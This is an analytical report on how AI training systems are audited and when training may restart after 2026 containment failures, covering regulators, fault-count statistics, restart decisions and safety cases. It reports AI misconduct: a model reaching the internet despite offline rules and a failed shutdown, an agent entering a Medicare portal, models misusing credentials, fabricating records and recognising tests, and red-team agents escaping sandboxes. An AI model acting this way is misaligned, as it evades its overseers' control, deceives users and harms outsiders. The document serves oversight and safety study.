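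Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct, while SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court. Certification could reward companies that submit to real scrutiny, but if developers can choose and pay their certifiers, strict certifiers will lose customers to lenient ones.

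### Promises and inquiries

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It may still have had some effect, since, according to thezvi, OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord.

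The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the attack can't have prompted it. The FTC's main concerns are unfair or deceptive business practices and competition, so it could more easily ask whether OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards than whether a grader rewards the wrong behaviour.

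An FTC settlement can also require audits for many years, and Facebook's two settlements show how much the terms matter. A 2012 settlement required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls were working, although Facebook had known since 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. Under a new settlement in 2019, Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can approve and remove the assessor, who must gather and test evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say.

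Authorities abroad are in a weaker position. Australian officials can examine the logs of the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent got into in June, but OpenAI holds the agent's rollout, which might explain why it did so. An Australian inquiry would probably need the company's cooperation to see the rollout.

### An accident investigator for AI

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, has most of what the voluntary reviews lacked. Congress funds it, and its investigators decide what to examine. They can enter accident sites, inspect relevant records and equipment, and issue subpoenas. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the board takes custody of them or releases them.

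The NTSB makes the airline and the manufacturer parties to an air crash investigation, and they supply engineers who know the aircraft. But the board's own investigator directs the work, and the parties may not release information about it without the board's permission. At OpenAI in 2026, by contrast, the outsiders needed the company's permission to publish.

Air operators must also notify the NTSB immediately of some failures, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control malfunction, even if nobody is hurt. A similar rule for AI could cover the failure of a shutdown control during a real alert. OpenAI would then have had to report the events of September 20 whether or not the model had done any harm. Requiring reports of specific failures seems a better way to find latent faults than requiring reports of injuries.

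METR has proposed part of such a system. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth to establish what drove the model's behaviour and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. The proposal would cover some of what the August report left out, but researchers would still need legal powers to investigate a company that refused.

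The Cyber Safety Review Board is a discouraging precedent. The US Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, modelled on the NTSB, to study major computer break-ins. It had no power to issue subpoenas, but in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, Microsoft corrected its published account of how intruders had obtained one of its signing keys. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating break-ins at US telephone companies. An investigator for AI would need both subpoena powers and a legal basis that makes it harder to abolish.

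An investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) might not be able to keep training stopped. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. No US agency has a clear equivalent of that power over AI training runs, so the developer decides when to restart. If the investigator also had the power to stop training, engineers may speak less freely to it because it could shut down their project.

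## Estimating how many faults remain

OpenAI's outside reviewers found several weaknesses, and the company's own agents found others, but neither list shows how many weaknesses both searches missed. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. Four statistical methods can use the results of a search to estimate how much it missed. Each relies on assumptions about the search that are often false. The examples below use invented numbers.

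### Two teams that search separately

In *capture-recapture*, a biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. Auditors can do the same with two teams that search one system without sharing their results:

estimated total = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) / faults found by both

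Suppose team A finds 40 faults, team B finds 30, and 20 faults are on both lists. Team A found two-thirds of team B's faults, so its own 40 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams found 50 different faults, so an estimated 10 remain. Chance alone makes this number uncertain, and a rough 95 percent interval for it is 0 to 20.

The formula assumes that the teams find faults independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the system contains 25 easy faults and 200 hard ones. Team A finds 24 easy faults and 16 hard ones, while team B finds 20 easy and 10 hard. Even if their finds are independent within each type of fault, they will share about 19 easy faults and one hard one. The counts are again 40, 30 and 20, so the formula still gives a total of 60 faults, but 175 remain to be found instead of 10.

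Teams of AI agents that run on the same model probably miss many of the same faults, so an auditor should treat their estimate as a minimum. Using different models, or people for one of the teams, would reduce this problem. If the teams divide the work, the overlap in what they find will be too small and the estimate too high.

Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same fault. If five of the 20 matches were pairs of different faults, the estimated total would rise to 80, with 25 still unfound.

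### Planting known faults

In *fault seeding*, one group plants faults in a copy of the system and another group searches it without knowing where they are. The share of planted faults that the searchers find is an estimate of their recall, so

estimated total = real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found

If the searchers find 40 of 50 planted faults, their recall is about 80 percent. If they also find 100 real faults, the estimated total of real faults is 100 × 50 / 40 = 125, which leaves an estimated 25 to find. With only 50 planted faults, the true recall could easily be from 67 to 89 percent, which would put the total between about 113 and 149.

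A more serious problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Engineers can plant only faults they can think of, which other engineers also tend to look for. If the searchers found 40 percent of the real faults instead of 80, the total would be 250. The same doubt applies to the injected errors that ByteDance used to test its search for defective accelerators.

A developer can reduce the problem by planting old faults from its own records, such as a wrong network permission that caused trouble two years ago. These faults are real, but they are only the ones that somebody managed to find. The searchers must not have access to the records. If they are AI models, the old repair notes must not have been in their training data either.

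### Counting faults reported only once

The mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *The population frequencies of species and the estimation of population parameters* (1953), Good developed an idea of Turing's into what statisticians now call the Good–Turing estimator:

chance that the next report is new ≈ faults reported exactly once / all reports

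Suppose a search produces 200 reports, many of them about the same faults, and 30 faults appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report describes a new fault is about 30 / 200, or 15 percent. To see why, pick one of the 200 reports at random. The fault it describes would be new to someone who had read only the other 199 if, and only if, it was one of those 30.

The result doesn't show how many faults remain, because a 15 percent chance of something new could come from a few faults that are fairly easy to find or from thousands that are very hard to find. In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao proposed a formula for the minimum number of unseen species that also uses the number seen exactly twice. If 30 faults had one report each and 15 had two, her formula would give 30² / (2 × 15), or at least 30 faults still unseen.

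In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and checks for errors. He treats the behaviours that the inputs trigger as species. A tester who has found no errors can still estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code, and use that as an upper limit on the chance that it will reveal a new error.

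The formula assumes that each report is a random draw from an unchanging process. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they record which inputs reached new code and try variations of them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer many times longer than planned to reach the intended level of risk. AI agents can read code and change their plans, which lets them adapt much more than a fuzzer can, so the bias could be at least as large for them.

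Ordinary record-keeping can also make the Good–Turing estimate useless. If staff merge duplicate reports, every fault appears once and the formula gives a 100 percent chance that the next report will be of a new fault. The same happens if engineers repair each fault before anyone else can find it. An auditor who wants to use Good–Turing needs the search team to keep duplicate reports.

### When a test finds nothing

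The *rule of three* covers tests with no failures. If a system fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n* (with 95 percent confidence)

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials.

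Even if the upper bound on the failure rate is only 0.3 percent, a developer that runs 100,000 rollouts a week could see up to 300 of them fail each week. The bound holds only if the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, which is often not the case with AI models. A thousand rollouts may come from only 20 different tasks. If the model always does the same thing on a given task, the developer effectively has 20 trials and can rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent. OpenAI noted in July 2026 that an evaluation is most useful when its rollouts resemble those in real deployment, including in length. A thousand one-hour tests will not reveal a fault that appears only after two days of work.

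A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models that often reason about how someone might be evaluating them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI because it had expected models to behave better when they knew about the test. The tests made these models look worse than they were, but an auditor can't assume that tests will always err in that direction.

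### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 argue that no practical amount of testing can show that software is reliable enough for the most dangerous uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, covers systems such as aircraft controls, for which a common target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

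Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. The first is to repair faults as they appear, plot how quickly failures become rarer and extrapolate, but they concluded that this still requires far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would very rarely fail together. But confirming that failures are independent at such low rates would require testing for about as long as before. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

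Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no real opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for *t* hours will survive another *s* hours is roughly

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving a million. Anyone who is confident after the test that it will survive a million hours must therefore have been nearly that confident before the test, based on other evidence.

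Testing an AI training system is easier in one respect, because a developer can run many rollouts at once. OpenAI searched millions of stored rollouts after the Hugging Face incident, so three million trials is now a realistic number. But those trials share servers, settings and software. If a network permission is wrong on every server and no model happens to use it, three million rollouts without an incident may provide very little evidence about what a model that explores more would do.

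### What testing can still contribute

The arithmetic in these papers is hard to dispute. Most critics instead question whether a system needs such extreme figures, or whether testing alone has to establish them.

Many safeguards have modest reliability targets. To show with 95 percent confidence that a shutdown control fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. Automated tests run every ten minutes would take about three weeks. The developer would have to repeat at least some of them after each relevant change, which is a good reason to keep the control simple.

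Another reply is to combine tests with mathematical proof. Unlike any set of tests, a proof can cover every possible input. But it only shows that a program meets its specification, so it would not have helped with a grader whose specification was wrong. Proving a small access check correct is also much easier than proving a whole training system correct.

Littlewood and Rushby turned this into a calculation in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They considered a complex safeguard backed up by one so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose tests show that the complex one fails once in 1,000 uses, and experts judge the chance that the simple one has any fault to be 1 percent. The chance that both fail on a given use is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The calculation doesn't assume that the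 two safeguards fail independently, the assumption Butler and Finelli had attacked.

The 1 percent is still a judgement, and it is believable only for a very simple system. A computer with no physical connection to the outside would probably be a simple enough way to keep a model off the internet. OpenAI's training environment is less simple because its infrastructure keeps the connections it needs to operate, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The calculation also assumes typical use, and a model that looks for flaws may not use the system in typical ways.

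### What OpenAI's agents found in the autumn

OpenAI's red-teaming in the autumn of 2026 is a good case for trying the four estimators because it was a large search of a system the company had just strengthened. Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI had isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication.

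OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the campaign. The company had teams of agents, running on its most capable models for security work, try to break out of isolated copies of its infrastructure. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agents received code and configuration details, and the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

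The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that gave them limited internet access, according to the statement quoted by Business Standard. They also escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and found ways to communicate between environments that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI repaired software, tightened network limits and notified vendors.

OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to get online without its monitors detecting it, according to its statement in The Tribune. This is reassuring about the monitors, but it does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Even a detected route is dangerous if the automatic shutdown fails, as it did in September.

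The August work may well have removed many faults, but nearly all the services that survived it still had at least one, even though they had presumably been reviewed in some way. This suggests that the first round of hardening ended well before further searching would have found little.

The phrase "almost every one" is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose there were 20 such services and the agents found a fault in 19. If faults are scattered at random, an average of three per service would leave about 5 percent of services with none, so the 20 services would have had about 60 faults that these agents could find. If the agents moved on after the first fault in each service, about 41 would remain. This estimate depends heavily on how the faults are distributed, since the agents would have found them all if no service had more than one.

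None of this can be extended to the rest of the training system, because services with outside connections are unusually exposed.

### Reading the discovery curve

A *discovery curve* plots the total number of faults found against the effort spent looking. It is steep at first and flattens as new finds become rare. Diario TI, citing Interesting Engineering, reports that OpenAI's agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on.

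A flatter curve could mean that few faults were left, that the agents had run out of new approaches to try, or that they had moved from easy services to hard ones. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that are unknown today, so it evidently does not think its agents found everything.

Even with exact counts, it is hard to predict how many faults remain. If three rounds of equal effort find 12, 6 and 3 faults, and the number keeps halving, only about three more will ever turn up. If the third round finds 4 instead of 3, the counts fit a different pattern, in which round n finds 12/n faults. If that pattern continues, the next 100 rounds will find about 41 more, nearly twice the 22 already found.

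Research on software testing gives some reason to expect the slower decline. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied fuzzing campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines could find the same known bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in a fixed time could require doubling the number of machines again. AI agents may do better because they can reason about code. Still, if each of the next few faults would have taken as many tokens to find as all the earlier ones combined, the hundreds of billions of tokens that OpenAI used are weak evidence that the search was complete.

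For an outsider to judge its search and plot the curve, OpenAI would have to publish more than the total number of faults. It would have to give the number of faults found and tokens used each week, and the dates of repairs and of any change of model or target. The dates matter because one repair connected with this work, in the isolation software Kata Containers, goes back to a security notice from February 2026, well before the autumn campaign.

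The estimators need other figures, none of which would tell an attacker how a fault works.

| Estimator | Data an outsider would need | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | How many faults each of two separate teams found, and how many both found | Agents on the same model may miss the same faults |
| Fault seeding | How many faults OpenAI planted, and how many the agents found | Planted faults may be easier to find |
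| Good–Turing | How many times agents reported each fault, including duplicates | Agents learn during the search, and repairs stop repeat finds |
| Rule of three | How many independent attempts failed after the last repair | Later models may try things that these agents did not |

OpenAI could probably calculate the Good–Turing figure from its own logs if many agents attacked the same copy of the system and the company kept every report. Fault seeding would be easy to add, because the agents worked on isolated copies where a planted fault could do no harm.

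Capture-recapture could mislead if it compared the agents' findings with those of METR and Redwood Research, which had also searched OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood finished on August 11, before the autumn campaign, and concentrated on monitoring, while the agents concentrated on containment. The two lists of faults might hardly overlap, and the formula would then produce a huge total that mostly reflected the difference in scope. A better second team would attack the same copies in the same weeks, using another developer's model.

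Exame notes that the researchers gave the agents hints as well as code. A model in an ordinary training run would usually have less information, so it might never find some of the faults that these agents found. For the same reason, a long series of failed attempts by well-informed agents would be stronger evidence that containment is sound than the same number of uneventful training runs.

OpenAI has since made this red-teaming continuous, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the company has reserved substantial computing power for it. The continuous search could help show why the curve flattened. If the number of faults found jumps when a new model joins the search, the earlier decline came at least partly from the limits of the old agents.

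### How often a fault causes trouble

Even a complete count of faults doesn't show how often they do harm. OpenAI made a similar point in December 2026 about *adversarial auditing*, in which AI agents look for situations that make another model misbehave. It warned that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the problems occur in actual use.

Auditors choose their tests to produce failures, and they can adapt each attempt to how the model responded to the last one. If an auditor gets a model to misbehave on the 5,000th version of a task, the developer knows that the behaviour is possible, but not whether users will create that situation every day or never. The rule of three can put an upper limit on how often typical trials fail, but those trials may miss a rare situation completely.

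OpenAI therefore combines auditing with fixed tests for known problems, which allow comparisons between models, and with monitoring of models during training and real work. *How we measure alignment* reports, for example, that auditors have found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a new test from it.

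Monitoring comes closest to measuring how often failures occur, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. OpenAI adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff also use models for research more than most customers do, so a rate measured inside the company may not apply elsewhere.

Another approach is to replay past conversations with a new model and count the failures. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, and compared the predicted failure rates with those in real use. For 95 percent of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11. If the method predicted one failure in 100,000 conversations, the real rate would usually be between one in 9,000 and one in 1.1 million. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but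 a developer whose limit was one in 100,000 could not tell from this prediction whether its model was within the limit.

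## When an audit counts as complete and training may restart

At some point a developer has to stop searching and decide whether to train again. People may then call the audit complete, but they can mean at least four different things:

- The auditors have checked every item on their list.
- They have applied every method in their plan.
- The rate of new findings has fallen below a set level.
- The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the audit and its repairs, is acceptable.

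Only the statement about residual risk describes the system itself. The other statements can all be true even if the system is too dangerous to run, because they describe the search for faults.

In a hypothetical case, a model in training can reach 200 internal services, and a flaw in any of them could give the model internet access. Auditors review all 200 services and repair the 28 flaws they find. They use both methods in their plan, code review and a comparison of settings, and find nothing new in the last week of searching.

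A test with planted faults then shows that these reviews find only about 70 percent of flaws. There were probably 40 flaws at the start, so 12 probably remain. If the model has a 5 percent chance of finding and using each one during a run, independently of the others, the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. A developer that accepts at most a 1 percent chance can't restart training with these flaws remaining.

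Conversely, the risk can become acceptable even if nobody has found any of the 12 flaws. If the developer puts a second barrier between all 200 services and the internet, and this barrier fails independently in one run in 50, the chance of an escape drops to about 0.9 percent.

### NASA's study of Toyota's throttles

A search that finds nothing is especially easy to misread. In 2010, after many reports of Toyota cars speeding up when drivers did not intend it, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the electronics that control the throttle. NASA's engineers spent about ten months analyzing more than 280,000 lines of software and testing the hardware and whole cars.

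In its February 2011 report, NASA identified no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers had described, but warned that the lack of proof did not mean such a failure could not occur. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, turned this account of what NASA's methods had found into a claim about the cars. He announced that there was no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, "Period."

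In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a different account from Michael Barr, a software engineer whose team had studied the source code for much longer. He testified that corrupted memory could stop a task that helped control the throttle, and that the backup checks might not catch the failure. He also said that NASA had believed the main processor's memory had error correction, when in the 2005 Camry it did not. The jury held Toyota liable for a 2007 crash that had killed one woman and injured another, and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

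Toyota has always denied that its software was at fault. Barr described a way the failure could happen, but the crash left no record showing that it happened that way. His point about the memory weakens the study even if Toyota is right about the crash, because a conclusion about how errors spread depends on which parts of the memory can correct them. Auditors of a training system should therefore list in their report the facts they took on trust from the developer, and test the most important ones.

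### The argument that no restart is justified

If no search can find everything, one might conclude that a developer should never restart. The argument has two premises:

1. Training may restart only if the auditors have found every latent fault.
2. No method can show that they have.
3. Therefore training may never restart.

The conclusion does not follow, because auditors could find the last fault without knowing that it was the last. The argument also needs the premise that a developer may restart training only if it can show that it has met the conditions, which is a reasonable demand after a serious incident.

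Premise 2 is true of a whole training system, for the reasons that limit statistical estimates and tests, but it is false of some parts. If an account has 40 permissions, an auditor can check all 40. A developer can also remove a component so that its faults no longer matter. Someone still has to confirm that the removal worked, because the OpenAI model that got online on September 20 was supposed to be working offline.

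Premise 1 is the weak one. It would also have ruled out starting the original training, because the faults were there before the incident, and it would ground every airliner. Someone who thinks nobody should train such models can accept this, but then their conclusion has little to do with the incident. The premise also treats all faults alike. In the example of the 200 services, a run with the same 12 flaws was unacceptable behind one barrier and acceptable behind two.

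A serious incident is evidence that the system has more faults, or worse ones, than the developer thought, so the developer should need more evidence to restart training than it needed to start.

A more careful version of the argument, which is much harder to answer, replaces "every latent fault" with acceptable risk. If a training run could do catastrophic harm, its acceptable probability of failure is tiny. No practical amount of testing can show that the probability is that small, so the developer can't show that the run is safe enough. The best reply is to change the run, for instance by training a weaker model or removing its outside connections, so that the worst outcome is less harmful and a higher probability of failure is acceptable. If nothing reliably limits the harm, the argument seems to succeed for that run.

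The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, draws the line in a similar place. He accepts some expected interference with other people's systems if the damage stays well within what OpenAI can pay, and OpenAI does pay, but he thinks potentially unlimited damage may be a very different case. He also quotes a stricter view from Sean Heelan, who thinks developers should run reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Heelan thinks that if this guarantee is hard to give, that is the lab's problem. Both recognise that much of the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to it.

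Waiting also has drawbacks. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other labs had comparable standards. This may explain why a company wants to restart, but it isn't evidence that the run is safe. A better reason to restart is that some safety research needs the same models and machines. OpenAI recognised this in August by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first.

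### A reactor that restarted with a fault nobody had found

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure. The plant had already shut down for refuelling, and it now needed the NRC's approval to restart.

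The NRC set up a special panel and wrote a restart checklist. Besides the lid, the list covered the root causes, other safety equipment, the plant's maintenance and engineering programmes and the way managers ran it. The company replaced the lid within months, but the wider inspections found faults unrelated to the lid that a search limited to corroded metal would have missed. After a serious leak, the plant would have to collect the spilled water in a sump and pump it back through the reactor. Debris could have blocked the sump's screen, or passed through it and damaged the high-pressure pumps.

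The NRC approved the restart, with conditions, on March 8, 2004, two years after the discovery. For five years, the company had to pay for annual outside assessments of its operations, engineering, handling of known problems and safety culture. It also had to shut the reactor down partway through the next fuel cycle to inspect it for leaks.

Even so, the search missed cracks inside the wall of the concrete building around the reactor. Workers found them in 2011 when they cut through the wall to install another new reactor lid. The company traced the cracks to a blizzard in 1978, so they had been there throughout the two-year shutdown. The NRC accepted that the building could still serve its purpose. If premise 1 were right, these cracks would have made the 2004 restart a mistake, which is hard to believe.

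The regulator handled the timing less well. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but then allowed it to run until February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. A separate regulator can also feel commercial pressure, though probably less than the plant's owner.

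### Repairs and stronger models

An audit describes the system as it was during the search, and repairs change that system. If the auditors' findings lead to 100 repairs, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of introducing a new fault, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one does. The auditors therefore have to test every repair and whatever depends on it. Each round of repairs is usually much smaller than the last, since 100 repairs would introduce two new faults on average, but it may not be if other teams keep changing the system in the meantime.

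OpenAI was rebuilding much of its research environment in August 2026, and a configuration error led to the incident on September 20. It is unclear when someone made the error, but a large rebuild is a likely time to introduce one.

A search can also go out of date even if the infrastructure doesn't change. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* notes that more capable models could discover weaknesses that security teams missed. This problem is hard to avoid because training is meant to produce a more capable model. By the end of a run, the model inside the sandbox may be better at finding flaws than any model that tested the sandbox beforehand.

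A developer can respond by repeating the search during the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal to use checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis, to red-team its sandboxes and research infrastructure. If the developer does this every ten days, the model is never more than ten days of training ahead of the checkpoint that last tested its restrictions.

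However, a checkpoint might detect the test and suppress the behaviour being tested. OpenAI suggests tracking how often models detect a test and setting thresholds at which the work must stop. The developer should also keep records of these tests out of later training data, because the next model could learn from them how to detect the tests.

### The restarts of 2026

In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the day after repairing the package server, before it understood the wider problem. Its later restarts were more deliberate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could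 resume.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skill and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It did not stop all training, so the work could resume in stages.

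| Decision | Stated basis for continuing | Who decided | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends its two-week pause, August | Harder and better-tested research environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI | The largest planned run, and many workloads not yet up to the new security standard |
| OpenAI starts its largest run, August 28 | Results from smaller runs, tests of the safeguards, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Any workload still below the new standard |
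| OpenAI resumes frontier training, October 1 | Stronger containment, after attacks by teams of agents | OpenAI | Live internet access |
| Anthropic resumes in stages, from August | The level of risk in each environment | Anthropic | Higher-risk environments, for several weeks, and outside hacking tests |

OpenAI ended the two-week pause mostly on the basis of steps it had taken. It had hardened its environments, tested them and extended its monitoring. This treats an audit as complete once the company has applied every planned method. The conditions for the largest run came closer to a judgement of risk because they concerned how the model behaved. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so an outsider can't tell whether the run met a standard or the company simply became comfortable with it.

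The September incident came a little over three weeks after the largest run began. Containment and the automatic shutdown both failed, which suggests that OpenAI had completed a programme of work without establishing that the result was good enough. A sound decision can have a bad outcome, so the incident does not prove that the August decisions were wrong.

OpenAI made the October restart conditional on the system being able to prevent a model's unauthorised access to the open internet at all times. No test can show that a barrier will always hold, so in practice the condition means that OpenAI found the remaining risk acceptable. ETV Bharat quotes a company statement indicating that the offline environment already existed when the model escaped it on September 20. The October restart therefore relied on the same restriction, with stronger enforcement.

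Critics had doubted that training offline was practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting data centres from the internet would effectively require moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did it alone. OpenAI gave its models a large stored copy of web content instead of live internet access. It was not acting alone, since Anthropic had started limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

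Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to security incidents, so it does not count as an audit pause.

In all four cases the company that would benefit from the restart also approved it. Employees quoted in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* say that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the company's day-to-day security decisions. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI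 says it takes such concerns seriously but recognises that it needs to move faster on security.

In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's safeguards. If the court agreed, an outside body would decide when development could resume, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse, but nobody has yet written an equivalent of the NRC's checklist.

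### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI published its own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28, three days before the restart. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

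Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already included both stages. It also defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore addresses residual risk directly, and a finished checklist can only be part of its evidence.

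A detailed account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes a case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another person writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
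4. During the run, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem, such as a newly found vulnerability, might invalidate the case, staff start a plan to pause all related runs.

The internal auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid, and the leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published them, so it is unclear how many applied to the decision to restart on October 1.

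The dissent report is probably the best of these ideas. People who have spent weeks arguing that a run is safe are badly placed to see what they have left out, and a colleague whose job is to find mistakes has a reason to look. It is also sensible to pause the run when nobody answers an alert, rather than let it continue. This pause would not have been enough on September 20, when someone acknowledged the alert within minutes but the shutdown failed.

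One objection is that all three leaders with vetoes work for the company and presumably share its deadlines. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees those decisions. The word "may" leaves the company free to skip the advisory group, and the committee's oversight is weaker than a requirement for its approval.

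Another objection is that the case lists risks and answers each one, which thezvi calls the enumeration pattern. Every answer can be good even if the list omits the real danger. He adds that even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI partly agrees, accepting that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

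thezvi would also count an attempt to break a rule as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This seems right. Had the three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses been enough to escalate the matter, senior staff would have had a reason to delay the next day's restart.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. A model trained under a careful safety case can still cause harm when employees use it, so the company needs a separate safety case for internal use.

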